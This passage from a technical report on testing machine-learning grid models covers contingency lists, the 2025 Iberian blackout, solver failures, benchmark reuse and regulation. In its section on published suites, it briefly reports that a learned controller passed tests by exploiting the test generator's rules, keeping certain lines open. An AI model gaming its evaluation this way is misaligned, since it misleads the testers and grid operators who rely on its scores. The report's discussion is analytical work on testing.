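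| P4 | A fault, and a circuit breaker that sticks | Mostly only at 300 kV or below |
| P5 | A fault, and failure of a protection device that has no backup | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P6 | Loss of a line, transformer or similar component, time to adjust, loss of another | Yes |
| P7 | Loss of two circuits on the same towers, or of a two-pole DC link | Yes |

"Other customers" are those the event itself does not cut off. In some of the "No" cases, American planners may still cut off up to 75 MW of these customers' demand in limited circumstances. In every category, the grid must remain stable, without cascading failures, and its equipment and voltages must stay within their limits.

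TPL-001 also lists extreme events, such as the loss of a whole substation, a gas pipeline that feeds several power stations, or a large load. It sets no performance requirement for these. If a simulation shows a cascade, the planner only has to evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful. The loss of two lines in quick succession is an extreme event if operators have no time to adjust the grid between them, and a P6 event if they do. Most double outages in the tests of learned models described earlier allow no adjustment, so a planner would not have to guarantee that the grid survives them.

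The European Union's regulation on system operation sorts contingencies by cause. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch or injection, such as a line or a generator. An exceptional contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is either several simultaneous losses without a common cause or a loss of generation larger than the reference incident, the sudden imbalance that reserves must be able to cover. Operators must list all ordinary contingencies that could endanger their grid, as well as exceptional ones when their impact would be high or when the weather or operating conditions make them much more likely. The N-1 criterion applies to every listed contingency, although operators get time to prepare remedies and are normally exempt if the consequences are only local. Operators do not have to secure the grid against out-of-range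 contingencies.

### How the list grows

A grid with 186 lines can lose three lines at once in 1,055,240 ways, and an exhaustive test would have to repeat each one under every operating condition. At the 4 milliseconds per power flow reported in the contingency-screening study, testing these triples would take about 70 minutes for one operating condition and 14 months to cover every hour of a year. Testing the roughly 600 trillion ways to lose nine lines would take some 76,000 years for a single condition. These figures leave out generators, transformers and any simulation over time.

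TPL-001 allows planners to study only the events on the list that they expect to have the worst effects, provided they record their reasons. This works well for familiar mechanisms such as overloads, but an event that causes damage in an unfamiliar way will probably rank too low, because the ranking relies on the same knowledge as the list.

A learned model adds another difficulty, because the outages that harm the grid most are not necessarily the ones that the model predicts worst. A tester can check for this by running the model on a random sample of the outages that the ranking discarded. If the model makes no errors on 300 such outages, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails on no more than about 1 per cent of the discarded set, under the conditions tested.

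Another way to reduce the list is to drop every combination below a probability threshold. The neural-network screening study assumed a probability of 0.0054 for each single outage. If lines fail independently, each combination of three outages has a probability of about 1.6 in ten million, so a threshold of one in a million removes them all. Yet exactly three of the 186 lines would be out about 6 per cent of the time. The threshold should therefore limit the total probability of the omitted combinations, as well as the probability of each one.

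Storms make this calculation unreliable. Suppose they occur 1 per cent of the time, and each of two neighbouring lines is out with probability 0.3 in a storm and 0.001 otherwise. Multiplying the lines' average outage rates then understates the chance of losing both by a factor of nearly 60. The probability of a double outage is one in a million in fair weather and 9 per cent in a storm, which is why the European list has to change with the weather.

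Grouping outages by cause also makes the list much shorter. On the 118-bus grid, removing every line at one bus gives only 118 cases, with about three lines lost per case on average. Planners can similarly group lines that share towers or plants that depend on the same gas pipeline. The method covers only the causes that someone has thought of, and a shared software setting is harder to identify from a map than a shared tower.

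Operating conditions also multiply the number of cases. With 186 outages, five load levels, four wind levels and three import levels, a full test has 11,160 cases. A tester can instead require every pair of values to occur together at least once, such as each outage with each load level and each load level with each wind level, which takes only 930 cases. However, a failure that requires a particular outage, high load and low wind together has only about a one in four chance of appearing, because each outage is paired with each load level in only one case, with one of the four wind levels.

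### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an investigative panel that eventually had 49 members from operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. Its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the blackout as the first of its kind and the most severe in Europe for over 20 years. Earlier cascades typically involved overloaded lines or low voltage, whereas excessive voltage caused this one.

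The voltage rose because of reactive power. A transmission line produces reactive power, which pushes the voltage up, and the current flowing through the line consumes it. A lightly loaded line therefore tends to raise the voltage. Operators counter this with generators and shunt reactors (large coils) that absorb reactive power.

Most of Spain's wind and solar plants could not respond to voltage, because the rules required them to run at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power proportional to active power. For example, a plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) will absorb only 8 Mvar when its output falls to 40 MW. This reduction in absorption raises the voltage, and the plant does not correct it.

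The sequence of events below comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The times of the oscillations come from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | First significant voltage swings in Spain |
| 12:03 | Oscillation in the Iberian grid, at 0.63 cycles per second |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation between Iberia and the rest of Europe, at 0.21 cycles per second |
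| 12:32:57 | Transformer trips in Granada; loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants trip in Badajoz; loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces; loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | AC lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | DC link to France stops carrying power |

The operators damped both oscillations by switching lines into service, reducing the flow between Spain and France, and holding the DC link at a fixed power. These steps followed an agreed protocol, but they also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. During the oscillations the voltage had at times been low, and operators had disconnected shunt reactors to support it. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not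 have time to do so.

Small generators, including household solar panels, had already begun to drop out. ENTSO-E estimates this early loss at about 525 MW, which brings the total to 2.5 GW by 12:33:18. Every plant that tripped while absorbing reactive power left more of it in the grid, which raised the voltage further and tripped more plants. As generation disappeared, the frequency fell, and automatic schemes in both countries disconnected customers to restore the balance. These schemes are designed for a shortage of power and could not stop an overvoltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that they can make one worse. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review by EPRI, an American research institute.

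The grid collapsed because it lacked a way to hold the voltage down, not because of the size of the loss. It had reserves for a loss of 2.5 GW, since the reference incident for continental Europe is 3 GW.

### Whether the listed contingencies would have revealed it

In their standard checks of the day's plans, regional coordination centres found no violations of the N-1 criterion, according to Power Peak Digest's summary of the panel's factual report. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, also assessed security that morning and concluded that it did not need to replace an unavailable generating unit in Andalusia for the rest of the day. The unit had become unavailable the evening before, and another had covered for it overnight. EPRI reports that the number of large voltage-controlling generators in service was the lowest of 2025.

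Red Eléctrica (2025) argued soon after the blackout that events had gone far beyond the N-1 criterion, which covers one failure. Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine incorrect disconnections of generation, which it calls "at least an N-9". It has an obvious interest in this reading, since the Spanish government's inquiry found too little voltage-control capacity and failures of planning (Giorgi, 2025).

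Treating the nine plant trips as independent makes the event look much rarer than it was. If each plant had an independent one in a thousand chance of tripping in a given minute, all nine would trip in the same minute about once in 10²⁷ minutes. They tripped together because the same rising voltage reached all of them. Because of this shared cause, the event resembles an exceptional contingency more than an out-of-range one in the European classes, although the definition requires simultaneous losses and these were spread over about 20 seconds.

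Planners can also treat the later trips as consequences of the first. The loss of a 355 MW injection in Granada is an ordinary contingency, which the grid should survive. A simulation of that loss would have exposed the danger only if it also calculated which plants would disconnect next. The European regulation requires operators to consider the voltages at which some older plants may disconnect. TPL-001 requires planners to simulate everything that automatic controls are expected to disconnect, but for generators it specifies only trips caused by low voltage.

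Even a simulation that included overvoltage trips could have missed the first one. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, well below the Spanish upper limit of 435 kV. EPRI thinks the most likely cause was how fast the voltage rose. Many renewable plants connect through a shared transformer between the 400 kV grid and a 220 kV collector network. The transformer can correct the voltage on the 220 kV side by changing its tap, but it typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before the first change. At some points the voltage on the 400 kV side rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, so the collector network could exceed its voltage limit while the 400 kV grid was still within its own. A steady-state calculation that stops at the 400 kV grid includes neither the delay nor the collector voltage.

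ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. Red Eléctrica could not have predicted those trips from the rules alone, and would have needed the actual settings of plants it did not own. Contrary to the operator's assumptions, some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, although ENTSO-E acknowledges that some may have had exemptions. Red Eléctrica says that in simulations by panel members from outside the company, the blackout did not occur when those units absorbed more.

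The list of outages was therefore only part of the problem. Simulating the same single outages with the actual protection settings and the generators' measured behaviour might well have shown a cascade. This is an inference from the mechanism, and it depends on data that the panel had difficulty obtaining from several Spanish companies after the blackout.

There had also been a warning on the evening of 22 April, when the voltage in south-west Spain rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV in places. Protective equipment disconnected some users of the transmission grid. EPRI links the timing to changes in trade with Portugal and France, falling solar output and less demand from pumped storage. No component had failed beforehand, so a list of outages would not have included this event. A tester who added recent near misses to the list would have had six days before the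 blackout to include a rapid change in scheduled output.

### Data centres that disconnect together

A smaller event in Virginia had already shown that customers' equipment can turn a routine fault into a large loss of load. On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line. The line's automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore it, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load then disconnected from the grid, according to NERC's review of the incident. Backup power systems at the data centres had counted the voltage dips. A typical design switches to its own supply after three dips in a minute and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to remove capacitors from service to bring the voltage down, but there was no blackout.

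The first fault in Virginia was an ordinary contingency. TPL-001 includes the loss of a large load, but only among the extreme events, and it requires planners to simulate automatic reclosing only where the reclosing happens within a second. The Virginia faults were on average 16 seconds apart. A study of a single voltage dip would have found that the data centres stayed connected, because their backup systems reacted to the number of dips.

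TPL-001 does mention customers who disconnect because of low voltage, but it bars planners from relying on those disconnections to bring the grid back within its steady-state limits. That is sensible when the danger is an overload, since less load would hide the problem, but in Virginia the disconnection itself was the problem. NERC has since issued alerts asking the industry for better models of large loads and for studies of how they behave during faults.

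### What a passed list leaves open

A model's result on a chosen list of events does not support a statistical inference about events outside the list. If a model handles all 186 single outages, the rule of three does not imply that it will fail on at most 1.6 per cent of future events, because the 186 outages are not a random sample of those events.

It is still reasonable to expect a model to handle some events outside its training data when the same physics governs them. CANOS-PF, trained on single line and generator outages, also performed fairly well on double outages, which follow the same power-flow equations. The Iberian event would have been much harder for such a model. The usual power-flow calculation assumes that each generator holds the voltage at its bus at a set value, so a surrogate trained on the results learns to model a grid with well-supported voltages. Nothing in that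 training would lead it to predict that plants at a fixed power factor let the voltage climb, or that they disconnect when it does. A conventional solver with the same assumptions would be wrong too, but engineers can correct its equations directly, while the surrogate needs new training data.

One response is to test under a broader range of stress. NERC's standard *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* requires planners to assess contingencies under extreme heat and cold. Kang (2025), in *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, explains that it fills a gap in TPL-001 and follows a 2023 order from the federal energy regulator. TPL-001 itself requires sensitivity cases, which vary assumptions such as the load, the transfers or the reactive capability of generators. A case with weak reactive capability resembles the conditions in Spain. However,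 planners may choose which assumption to vary, and they need not fix a problem that appears in only one sensitivity case.

Planning for a broader range of conditions also costs money, because a grid that must survive weak voltage support at all times needs more generators online or more equipment that absorbs reactive power. Training a model on a wider range may reduce its accuracy in ordinary operation, as it did for CANOS-PF when half of its training cases were near the limit of feasibility. A tester can widen the ranges only of quantities that the simulator contains.

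If the simulator includes overvoltage trips, a search that is not tied to a list can follow the rising voltage from one disconnection to the next, without trying 600 trillion combinations of nine. Adaptive stress testing found chains of events in aircraft encounters in much this way. Nobody has to name the sequence of events in advance, but the simulator still has to include the mechanism that causes it. No search could have discovered the data centres' behaviour in a simulator whose loads do not count voltage dips.

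The remaining reply accepts that some events will be missed, and adds a detector that switches control to a safer method when the grid looks unfamiliar. It is hard to define "unfamiliar". On 28 April, wind and solar output followed the usual pattern for a spring day, and the voltage was mostly within the official range until shortly before the collapse. A detector that compared each reading with its limit would have detected little. One that measured how fast the voltage changed might have raised an alarm at 10:30, two hours before the blackout, but it would also have to raise no alarm on most other days. A detector that checks the grid every five minutes and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time produces about 1,050 false alarms a year, or about three a day.

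The fallback also has to work in the time available. Operators had 21 seconds between the trip in Granada and the point at which ENTSO-E considers the collapse irreversible. Switching from a surrogate to a physical solver takes less time than that, but would not have helped if the solver used the same wrong assumptions about generators. Starting a gas-fired plant takes far too long. Shunt reactors that switch on automatically at high voltage are a better fallback for this kind of failure, because they respond to the voltage even if nobody foresaw the cause. EPRI describes such automatic schemes as effective but not widely used in Spain, and ENTSO-E's panel recommends that defence plans account for fast voltage changes.

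## Simulators, data and reuse: the difficulties of running the tests

The right answer for each test event nearly always comes from a simulator, and simulators are least reliable in the extreme states that a test team most wants to test. Engineers mostly check their models of generators, loads and protection against ordinary operation, so the models are partly guesswork outside those conditions. The calculations also become less reliable when a grid is close to the most power it can carry, because a tiny change in load then produces a large change in voltage. Small errors in the data become large errors in the result, and the Newton-Raphson method often finds no solution.

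### Cases without an answer

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested a learned controller that adjusts 48 generators to keep a grid's frequency near 60 cycles per second. The test used a 140-bus model of the north-eastern American network and removed the 20 most heavily loaded lines and the 20 largest generators, one at a time. The power-flow solver found a solution for every generator outage but for only one line outage, so the result excludes the other 19 line outages. The controller held the frequency in all 21 solved cases.

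| | Tested | Solved | Passed | Pass rate, solved cases | Pass rate, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator outages | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Line outages | 20 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5–100% |
| Total | 40 | 21 | 21 | 100% | 52.5–100% |

The lower end of each range in the last column counts unsolved cases as failures, and the upper end counts them as passes. Shamseldein attributes the unsolved cases to the solver, because this grid model is known to be numerically difficult. That may be right, but these lines carry the most power, so losing one is also more likely than most outages to cause a real voltage collapse.

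When Newton-Raphson fails, it can be unclear whether the case has no solution or the method didn't find it. Every case in the dataset from Rivera and colleagues has a known solution, so failures on it are purely numerical. Starting with all voltages equal, the method solved 95.2 per cent of the test cases on the 57-bus grid, 43.4 per cent on the 500-bus grid and none on the 2,000-bus grid.

*High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) counts unsolved cases as unstable instead of leaving them out. It counted 5,629 of its 57,122 single and double outages as unstable because the solver failed, the grid split into islands or small oscillations grew. This is more cautious, but it overstates the danger if some of the solver failures are numerical. A surrogate that correctly labelled such a case safe would be marked as having missed an alarm.

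Excluding unsolved cases is more misleading for controllers, because a controller's actions affect which cases the solver can solve. Suppose two controllers each face 1,000 outages. Controller A ends in an unsolvable state 10 times and overloads a line in 40 of the other cases. Controller B ends in an unsolvable state 100 times and overloads a line in 20 of the others. Excluding the unsolved cases gives failure rates of 4.0 per cent for A and 2.2 per cent for B. If the unsolved cases are real collapses, the true rates are 5 and 12 per cent.

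The tester should therefore keep every case and retry the unsolved ones with another method. Continuation, which Shamseldein also suggests, changes the grid in small steps and starts each calculation from the previous solution. The tester can weaken a line gradually until it is fully out of service. If the method stops finding solutions before then, that is strong evidence of a real collapse. Cases that remain unresolved need their own row in the results, and the pass rate becomes a range, as in the table.

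Testers also leave out outages that split the grid. Rahman and Kekatos (2026), in *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, ran 1.6 million outage cases on a synthetic Texas grid with 6,717 buses, but excluded every line whose loss would split it. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026) removes such outages before timing its solver. These outages are harder to simulate because each separated part, or island, needs its own reference generator in the calculation, but they can cut customers off without any further failure. A tester can solve each island separately and count the demand in any island without generation as lost load.

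### Tests that every controller passes

Shamseldein's simulator rebalances generation and load at every step, which keeps the frequency near normal under any controller. The average lowest frequency was 59.407 cycles per second with both the learned controller and the conventional one, so Shamseldein concedes that frequency cannot separate them. The conventional controller did better in an analysis of small oscillations, where it more than doubled the damping of the main oscillation (from 0.0098 to 0.0222) while the learned controller left it unchanged. Shamseldein argues, however, that this kind of analysis cannot capture how the learned controller works.

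A test team can detect this problem with little effort by first running a controller that does nothing and one that is deliberately bad. If both pass, the pass mark is useless for comparing controllers.

A surrogate can also pass a test with an answer that no operator would accept. The power-flow equations can have several solutions for the same loads, typically one with normal voltages and others with much lower ones. Scoring a model against a stored solution penalises it for finding a different valid one. Rivera and colleagues' mismatch score avoids this, but a low-voltage solution has no mismatch either, so they also check whether the predicted voltages and angles are plausible.

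### Few disturbances and confidential grids

Records of real disturbances would be the best check on a simulator, but there are few, and NERC's 62 large transmission events were spread over many grids. Operators also keep detailed grid models confidential, partly because the models would help an attacker. Even the official panel on the Iberian blackout had trouble getting data from several companies. Shamseldein presents the learned controller as a way to use grid operators' years of archived records, but trained it on 12 hours of simulated operation.

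Researchers therefore rely on synthetic grids, which imitate the structure of real grids without copying any of them. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow* uses two fictitious grids that represent the structure of European transmission, the larger with 9,241 buses. The synthetic Texas grid comes with a year of operating conditions at five-minute intervals. Such grids have realistic sizes, typical connections between buses and plausible load patterns, which is enough to compare methods and test whether they work at full scale.

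Synthetic grids lack the particular weak points of a real grid, including mistakes such as the divergent protection settings in Spain, because their plants have whatever settings the builder assumed. Good results on a synthetic grid are therefore evidence about a method, but only weak evidence about how it will perform for a given operator. Reduced models such as the 140-bus one leave out even more detail. They represent whole regions by a few equivalent generators and lines, so some outages in the model may not correspond to any single real event.

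The best remedy is to run the tests where the data is held. Rivera and colleagues' program can generate cases from any grid stored in two common file formats, so an operator could build a test suite from its own confidential grid model and publish only the scores. Outsiders could not check those scores, so an auditor with access to the model would have to. Operators can also replay their own near misses. If a simulator of the Spanish grid could not reproduce the voltage surge of 22 April 2025, its results for high voltages would deserve little trust.

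### What a moderate suite costs

A suite that tests 1,000 contingencies under each of 500 operating conditions has 500,000 cases. The table estimates how long the suite would take to run at published speeds. The estimates are rough because those speeds come from grids of different sizes.

| Calculation | Published speed | Time for 500,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised power flow, large grid | over 1 million per second | under a second, plus several seconds of preparation |
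| AC power flow on one graphics processor | 0.09–0.34 ms each | 46 seconds to 3 minutes |
| AC power flow in the 2020 contingency-screening study | about 4 ms each | 33 minutes |
| Optimal power flow and stability check on 384 processor cores | 57,122 in about 5 hours | 44 hours |
| Rollout controller run for a day after each outage, one machine | 84 seconds per simulated week | 69 days |

The first speed comes from *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025), the second from *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* (2026), and the fourth from *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis*. The last is for Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller and excludes the time the simulator takes to run.

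Running the suite on a surrogate model takes little computation, and the tester can store the reference answers and reuse them for every later version. A controller has to be simulated again for each new version. Most of the computation therefore goes into testing controllers and into any calculation that goes beyond a steady-state power flow.

Searches over switching options are even larger. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors* estimates that a full N-1 check of every option requires hundreds of millions of power flows, and considers AC methods infeasible at that scale. At 0.1 milliseconds each, 300 million AC power flows would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, which is too slow for a control room but acceptable for a test team.

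Creating varied cases can take more computation than solving them. Rivera and colleagues ran an optimisation to find a feasible operating point for each new combination of loads and outages. They produced 159,600 cases for each of their five smaller grids but only 61,800 for the 2,000-bus grid, because they lacked the computing power for more.

### Keeping a published suite informative

Developers will train on a published suite, or at least keep whichever version of their model scores best on it. The score then no longer measures how well the model would handle unseen events. Keeping the best-scoring version is enough to cause this, even without training on the suite. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions on the same 1,000 cases, and each version has a true failure rate of 5 per cent, with failures independent between versions. The best version will typically fail in only about 3.3 per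 cent of those cases, but in about 5 per cent of 1,000 new ones.

If the organiser hides the cases and returns only a score, developers cannot train on them. They can still submit 100 versions and keep the one that scores best by chance, so the organiser has to limit submissions or reserve a second set of cases for one final run. Hiding the cases stops outsiders from finding errors in them.

Regeneration means drawing new cases from the same program for every test. It prevents memorising and lucky selection, even if the program is public. But new cases do not help when a model exploits the program's rules. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller avoided most attacks by keeping certain lines open, which would work equally well in newly generated weeks. Draws also differ in difficulty, so testers comparing two versions of a model should run both on the same draw.

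Holding out a whole type of contingency from training comes closest to testing for unforeseen events. CANOS-PF, trained on single outages, did well when tested on double outages. Rivera and colleagues also held out grid sizes, training models on the 118-bus grid and testing them on the 57-bus and 500-bus grids, and all three models struggled. But an operator wants the model in service to have trained on every known danger. If the developer adds the held-out type to the training data after the test, the operator receives an untested version of the model.

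Regeneration is probably the best choice for routine use because it takes little effort for surrogates and needs no secrecy. An occasional test with a type of event known only to the test team would cover what regeneration misses.

### When the model or the grid changes

A test result applies to one version of a model on one version of the grid. In Shamseldein's study, a safety check rejects any proposal from the learned controller that it predicts would overload a line or disturb the frequency too much, and the conventional controller takes over for that step. The share of rejected proposals shows how often the learned controller is actually in control.

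| Model or grid | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| Version with the main reported results | 0.78% |
| Retrained on a tenth of the data | 0.0% |
| Retrained on half the data | 16.4% |
| Retrained on all the data | 14.0% |
| Another retrained version, five control speeds | 95–100% |
| Grid with its original inertia | 99.9% |
| Grid with inertia reduced by the study's 50% setting | 11.5% |

Retraining on the same data raised the rejection rate from 0.78 per cent to 14 per cent, and another retrained version was nearly useless. Shamseldein attributes the fact that the amount of data affected results irregularly to chance in training. A developer who retrains a model therefore cannot assume the old test result still holds, even if nothing else has changed.

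Inertia is the resistance of heavy rotating generators to changes in frequency. Shamseldein attributes the rejection of 99.9 per cent of the learned controller's proposals to its having trained on a grid with less inertia. This is hard to reconcile with the training data, in which inertia ranged from 3 to 8 seconds, because the original grid's value of about 5.2 falls within that range. The frequency stayed normal in this test too, but because almost all the proposals were rejected, that result provides evidence about the conventional controller and the simulator and almost none about the learned controller.

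For a surrogate, the simplest policy is to rerun the whole suite after every change to the model, the wiring or the protection settings, since this takes minutes. A change to the grid also requires new reference answers. For a controller, a tester might rerun all past failures and a random sample of past successes, and compare the old and new versions case by case. Between tests, the operator can monitor the rejection rate. This controller makes ten proposals a second, so at the reported rate an hour would include about 280 rejections. A sustained rise well above that would be a good reason to retest.

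### Several controllers on one grid

Two controllers that each pass when tested separately can still fail when they run together. Suppose a line is overloaded by 40 MW and a parallel line has 60 MW to spare. Either controller alone would solve the problem by moving 40 MW to the parallel line. If both act at once, they move 80 MW and overload the parallel line by 20 MW.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, simulated what happens as more operators adopt AI. In their model, power producers and companies that buy power for groups of customers take turns to change how much they produce or consume. Each gains from its own choice, but all of them lose when production and consumption do not match. An operator picks action a with probability

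Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where u is the operator's payoff and the sum runs over all the actions it can consider. A high T means that it nearly always picks the best action, and a low T means that it often picks a worse one. Operators with AI could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only small changes from their current position.

Each level of adoption had 50 simulations of 1,000 turns. With three AI users of each kind, the system quickly reached a state close to the best possible and mostly stayed there. As the number rose to six, ten and twelve of each kind, more and more runs fell into a much worse state and did not recover. This happened because operators with a full range of actions, unlike those limited to small steps, occasionally make a very large mistake that the next operators may be unable to correct.

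This is weak evidence about AI on real grids. Tapia and colleagues gave the AI users three other advantages in separate simulations (faster decisions, more reliable communications and a higher T), and none of these caused a similar decline. They also could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. In their attempt, every operator had the full range of actions and many runs fell into the same bad state, so the cause seems to be large random mistakes, whether or not AI makes them. The simulations have no line limits in their payoffs and no equipment failures, although RAND's article for general readers describes them as simulations of "a working power grid".

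Still, the mechanism is plausible, and no test of a single controller could detect it. A test team can run the suite with several copies of a controller and with other companies' controllers, and vary the number of controllers. The simulations also suggest that limiting step size could be a safeguard. When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI users to small steps, the runs settled into a stable state, although it was less efficient than the best one. RAND recommends that regulators provide test environments where companies can try such systems before using them on the grid.

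### Operators and learned advice

When an operator decides whether to follow a model's advice, the outcome depends on the operator as well as the model. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes a trial of ACAT, an early prototype from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that recommends how to prevent overloads and voltage problems after an outage. One participant worked through seven scenarios on a 118-bus grid in a replica control room, with and without the tool.

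The participant was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios and trusted it less than the written procedures in five. ACAT identified locations by bus number, while operators know substations by name. It also too often recommended cutting off customers, whereas the participant solved every scenario without doing so. It never recommended switching lines or starting idle power plants, which are both common remedies.

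A test of the advice alone would also miss what the participant did with it in one scenario. Using ACAT, he found a solution that removed every violation in the practice simulation, but then decided that fewer steps would be enough and carried out a different plan on the main system. The violations that remained were larger in total than in the run without ACAT. In the hardest scenario, the standard solver found no solution, so the participant had only the procedures and ACAT. He removed all violations with ACAT but took 746 seconds, compared with 560 seconds without it, when only a very small violation remained.

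The trial had only one participant, so it cannot show whether ACAT helps operators in general. He also saw each scenario more than once and solved one from memory. A larger trial should give several operators scenarios they have not seen before and include some deliberately wrong advice to test whether they reject it. The main measures should be the state of the grid after the operator has acted and the time taken.

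### What to report

A test report should contain at least these results:

- for each contingency, the number of cases, the number of failures and the largest error
- the worst case in the whole suite, with the inputs needed to reproduce it
- the numbers of missed alarms and false alarms, alongside the numbers of dangerous and safe cases
- every excluded or unsolved case, with the reason
- the same results for the tools that the operator already uses

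The report should give the versions of the model, the grid and the simulator, since a change in any of them can invalidate the result.

Results for each contingency are easy to publish, but papers often omit them. Rahman and Kekatos sorted the outages on the Texas grid by expected difficulty for their method, then plotted the errors for every 300th one, 29 outages in all. The errors in that sample are close to those on the intact grid, but the sample would probably miss an outage with unusually large errors. A file with one row per outage would show whether there are any.

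A fair comparison with existing tools has to account for hardware. Rahman and Kekatos found their neural network substantially faster than Newton-Raphson, but they ran the network on a powerful graphics processor and Newton-Raphson as eight processes on an ordinary processor. According to *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian*, a Newton-Raphson solver on a single graphics processor is about as fast as optimised solvers on 80 ordinary processor cores. The neural network's advantage might shrink or disappear against such a solver. An operator has little reason to accept the network's errors if Newton-Raphson is fast enough on the hardware they would buy for the network.

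## What regulators and industry bodies require

Neither North American nor European rules for power grids require operators to test a machine-learning model on a set of contingencies before using it. Several bodies now ask for evidence about such models, but mostly in broad terms such as robustness, continuous testing and human oversight.

### Grid standards and state inquiries

NERC published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024. Its reliability standards do bind grid companies, but they concern the grid itself. TPL-001, for example, lists the equipment losses that a grid must withstand but sets no error limit for the program that simulates them. A planner could therefore replace a conventional solver with a machine-learning surrogate that misses 1 per cent of overloads without breaching any such limit, although the resulting plan might still violate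 the standard.

NERC's newest AI-related proposals would cover large electrical loads, such as the data centres that disconnected in Virginia, not models that help to run the grid. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the proposals would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. NERC's board and federal regulators still have to approve them.

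A company can be penalised if a model's output leads it to break a reliability standard. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) calls it an open question whether an AI-driven decision carries the same liability as a human one. Even unintentional violations can be penalised, and NERC considers whether the company had a compliance programme, so records of contingency tests might help a company defend itself. But this kind of enforcement begins with a violation, so a company whose model would fail in a rare outage faces no penalty until that outage happens.

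According to Mondaq, any system with access to the grid's critical computer equipment must meet NERC's cybersecurity requirements for access control, change management and vulnerability assessment, which may be difficult when a company updates its models often. These controls could alert a company that a model has changed, but they do not show how the new version performs when the grid loses a line.

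State regulators have only begun to collect information. Mondaq found that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had formal guidance on AI in utility operations and only Arizona had opened an inquiry. New York's Public Service Commission followed on 17 September with an order that gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and required them to disclose their procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order defines AI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which is broad enough to include both surrogates and learned controllers.

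The commission lists "functional brittleness" among the risks, which is close to the problem of a model that works until conditions change. It plans to judge the utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", which are general documents about managing AI. The commission will learn from an inventory where utilities use models, which it needs to know before it can ask for test results.

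ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of the electric load in Texas, reviewed its options for using the technology in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), but the review sets no requirements. It lists two machine-learning tools in use at the time. One forecasts large flexible loads and the charge held in batteries, and the other detects unusual market prices. Neither switches lines or sets generator outputs. ERCOT also sees a role for models that give operators real-time recommendations, which would bring machine learning closer to controlling equipment.

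### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal duty to test learned models in critical infrastructure. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out.

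The 2024 text of the EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble describes a narrower group of systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure.

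On that reading, a classifier that warns operators of dangerous outages probably qualifies, because the grid can run without it. A dispatch network is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger people, but the grid depends on it to set the generators' output. The recital therefore leaves room for the law to cover the warning tool and exempt the one that controls the generators, which would be a strange result. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification. The final version may settle the question.

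Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, which backup or fail-safe plans can help achieve. A line outage is a fault in a grid model's environment, so a provider that never tested its model on outages would struggle to show that the model complies.

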